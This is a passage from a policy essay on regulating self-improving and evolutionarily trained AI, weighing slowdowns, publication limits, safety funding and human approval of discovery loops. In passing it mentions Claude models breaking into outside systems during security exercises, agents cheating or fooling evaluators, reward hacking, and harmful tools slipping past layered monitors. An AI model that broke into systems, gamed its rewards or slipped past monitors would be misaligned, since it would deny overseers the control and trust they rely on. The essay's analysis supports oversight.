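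The institute also uses Anthropic's own warnings to argue against the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." Evan Hubinger, who led the research on learned optimisers and now heads alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. These remarks make it harder to say that only outsiders think the danger is serious. They don't prove that Anthropic should stop, because it could believe that a less careful company would take its place.

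The urgency of the problem depends on how close companies are to full autonomy. John Thickstun told Fortune that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and called the result "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity." The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports Aguirre's view of the trend, but people there still supervise the work.

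Aguirre's criticism depends on how much control people have, not on whether a system is evolved or hand-designed. It applies to a pipeline that AI runs and redesigns without supervision, even if every update uses a gradient, but not to ES fine-tuning that people supervise. Human control is probably a better basis for rules than the type of algorithm, because it is more closely related to the danger and the rules would be harder to avoid by changing methods.

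### Putting safety work first

Sheth and colleagues take a less restrictive position. They want researchers to address the special risks of open-ended research before anyone deploys the results, but they don't want to limit the research broadly. They ask funders to set aside money for work on these risks and policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They also want companies to test their safeguards thoroughly and assess catastrophic risks with outside experts.

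OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can add new skills to itself, is a small example of why advocates of differential development worry about whether safeguards arrive before capabilities. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public collection of skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. By then, fixing them meant changing something many people already relied on.

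However, finishing the safety work by deployment can be too late. Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises, and a company can use a discovery loop to improve its own models for months without releasing anything. The safety work needs to come before a system gets internet access or real credentials, or helps build its successor.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that in open-ended AI, improving any two of speed, novelty and safety unavoidably makes the third worse. This seems too strong. Better tests can make a search safer without making its results less original. In the permission-check experiments, retesting removed most of the unsafe programs, and the search still found programs that were much more efficient. But tests take time and money, and a company in a race will be tempted to run fewer of them.

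### Different advice for different methods

It would be a mistake to speed up or slow down "evolved AI" as a whole. The five cases compared at the start call for quite different treatment:

| Case | Sensible policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Spend most of the safety budget here | It is far more likely than evolution from scratch to produce the first very powerful systems |
| ES fine-tuning | Apply the same rules as for GRPO, and test behaviour the reward doesn't cover | It isn't clearly more dangerous |
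| Learned update rule | Continue the research, but study side effects before using a rule on a frontier model | A useful rule can quickly spread into pipelines |
| Foundation-model discovery loop | Limit what the loop can change and what it can reach | It is cheap, hard to detect and already capable |
| Agents evolved from scratch | Allow small simulations, but don't fund a race to general AI | Danger per system is probably high, and waiting costs little |

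Discovery loops call for the widest range of precautions. A careful check before use may be enough for a narrow program from AlphaEvolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's self-editing agents need a secure sandbox and regular retesting. The strictest limits should apply to AI that redesigns the training of frontier models, because a mistake could affect every later model. All three could use the same foundation model and similar search software, so a rule for "evolutionary search" would treat them alike.

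Learned update rules show the limits of favouring one route. If a government stopped funding them because they might lead to AI-GAs, it would also lose better ways to train ordinary models, while companies could continue the work privately. It makes more sense to fund a direct comparison, in which researchers train the same language model with a learned rule and a human-written one and look for differences in reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour.

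The case for holding back is stronger for agents evolved from scratch, and restraint is more likely to succeed because few organisations are trying to build powerful ones. Clune values this research partly because it could reveal how intelligence arises, and small simulations can help answer that question without producing anything dangerous. He also raises an ethical problem that the risk model leaves out. Natural evolution caused enormous animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a large enough simulation might do the same if its creatures could feel. Clune asks whether people should ban algorithms that create such suffering and look for AI-GAs that don't need it. Nobody knows how to tell when a simulated creature can suffer, which is another reason not to rush into very large simulations.

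### Four policies and the objections to them

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time for safety work, some of which can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose that making a system safe takes five two-year experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. They will take at least ten years however much money is spent, so even a two-year delay in AI development could decide whether they finish in time.

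The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that AI developers didn't heed the institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. People also doubt the motives of companies that ask for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before calling for a pause. A pause would tend to keep the leading companies in the lead, so rivals have some reason to be suspicious even if the safety concern is real.

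Countries and companies would also have to check that others had stopped, which is difficult when a search can look like ordinary computing. Anthropic's research institute plans to work with others on systems that could make a slowdown credible, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That work is useful even if no one agrees to a pause soon, because the systems would take time to build.

A slowdown that covered only AI research could also backfire. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's argument that better hardware lets people build powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding. If training methods stood still while chips kept getting cheaper, large evolutionary searches would become more affordable and hand-designed pipelines would lose some of their advantage. A long pause should therefore limit very large computations of every kind, not just the training of language models.

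Differential-development reasoning recommends restricting the publication of learned update rules. Bostrom warned that it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many people share it, and nobody can take back a learned update rule after releasing it. Anthropic already withholds information of this kind, as its redactions to METR's assessment show.

The same secrecy stops outsiders from checking a company's claims, and it can protect a commercial lead as well as the public. Clune decided in 2019 that it was better to discuss AI-GAs openly than to leave the subject to a few experts. That was probably right for a broad idea like his, because critics needed to know about it to study the risks. But if researchers had a working recipe that made self-improvement much cheaper, they could describe its dangers and failures publicly, share the details with independent testers,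 and otherwise keep the recipe private. Someone would still have to choose the testers, and a company shouldn't be able to pick only friendly ones.

**Funding safety work** is the easiest policy to adopt, because one funder can start without anyone else's agreement. Good projects include testing whether ES and GRPO spread reward hacking equally, finding out which behaviors survive a long search, and building evaluators that agents can't easily fool. Clune wanted researchers on AI-GAs to do some of this work themselves and stay in constant contact with safety specialists.

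The objection is that safety research can also make a dangerous method more useful. Anchored weight decay, for instance, preserves a model's other skills as well as its safe behaviour during ES training, so more developers may decide to use ES. That is acceptable if ES is about as safe as the alternative. A similar improvement for agents evolved from scratch would be more worrying, because it could draw developers to a method they would otherwise have ignored. Funders should therefore prefer projects that also help hand-designed pipelines, or that reveal problems without making evolutionary search more powerful.

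Developers could limit a loop's autonomy by letting it suggest any change but requiring a person to approve those that affect its evaluator, its permissions or the foundation model itself. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping systems in sandboxes and restricting actions with serious consequences until oversight improves. Simple automated monitors could check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors, and eventually to people. Such monitoring would have caught some of the failures in discovery loops, but it would miss a harmful tool that looks harmless to every monitor.

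Human approval slows research, and it offers little protection if people approve hundreds of changes a day without understanding them. A company that keeps people closely involved may also fall behind one that doesn't. The limits should therefore be strictest for the few changes that could do lasting damage, and laws could apply them to every company with a frontier model. Before developers relax such limits, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hope to do with their hyperagents, an independent team should try to make the agents cheat under the relaxed limits. If the team succeeds, the loop should keep its old limits.
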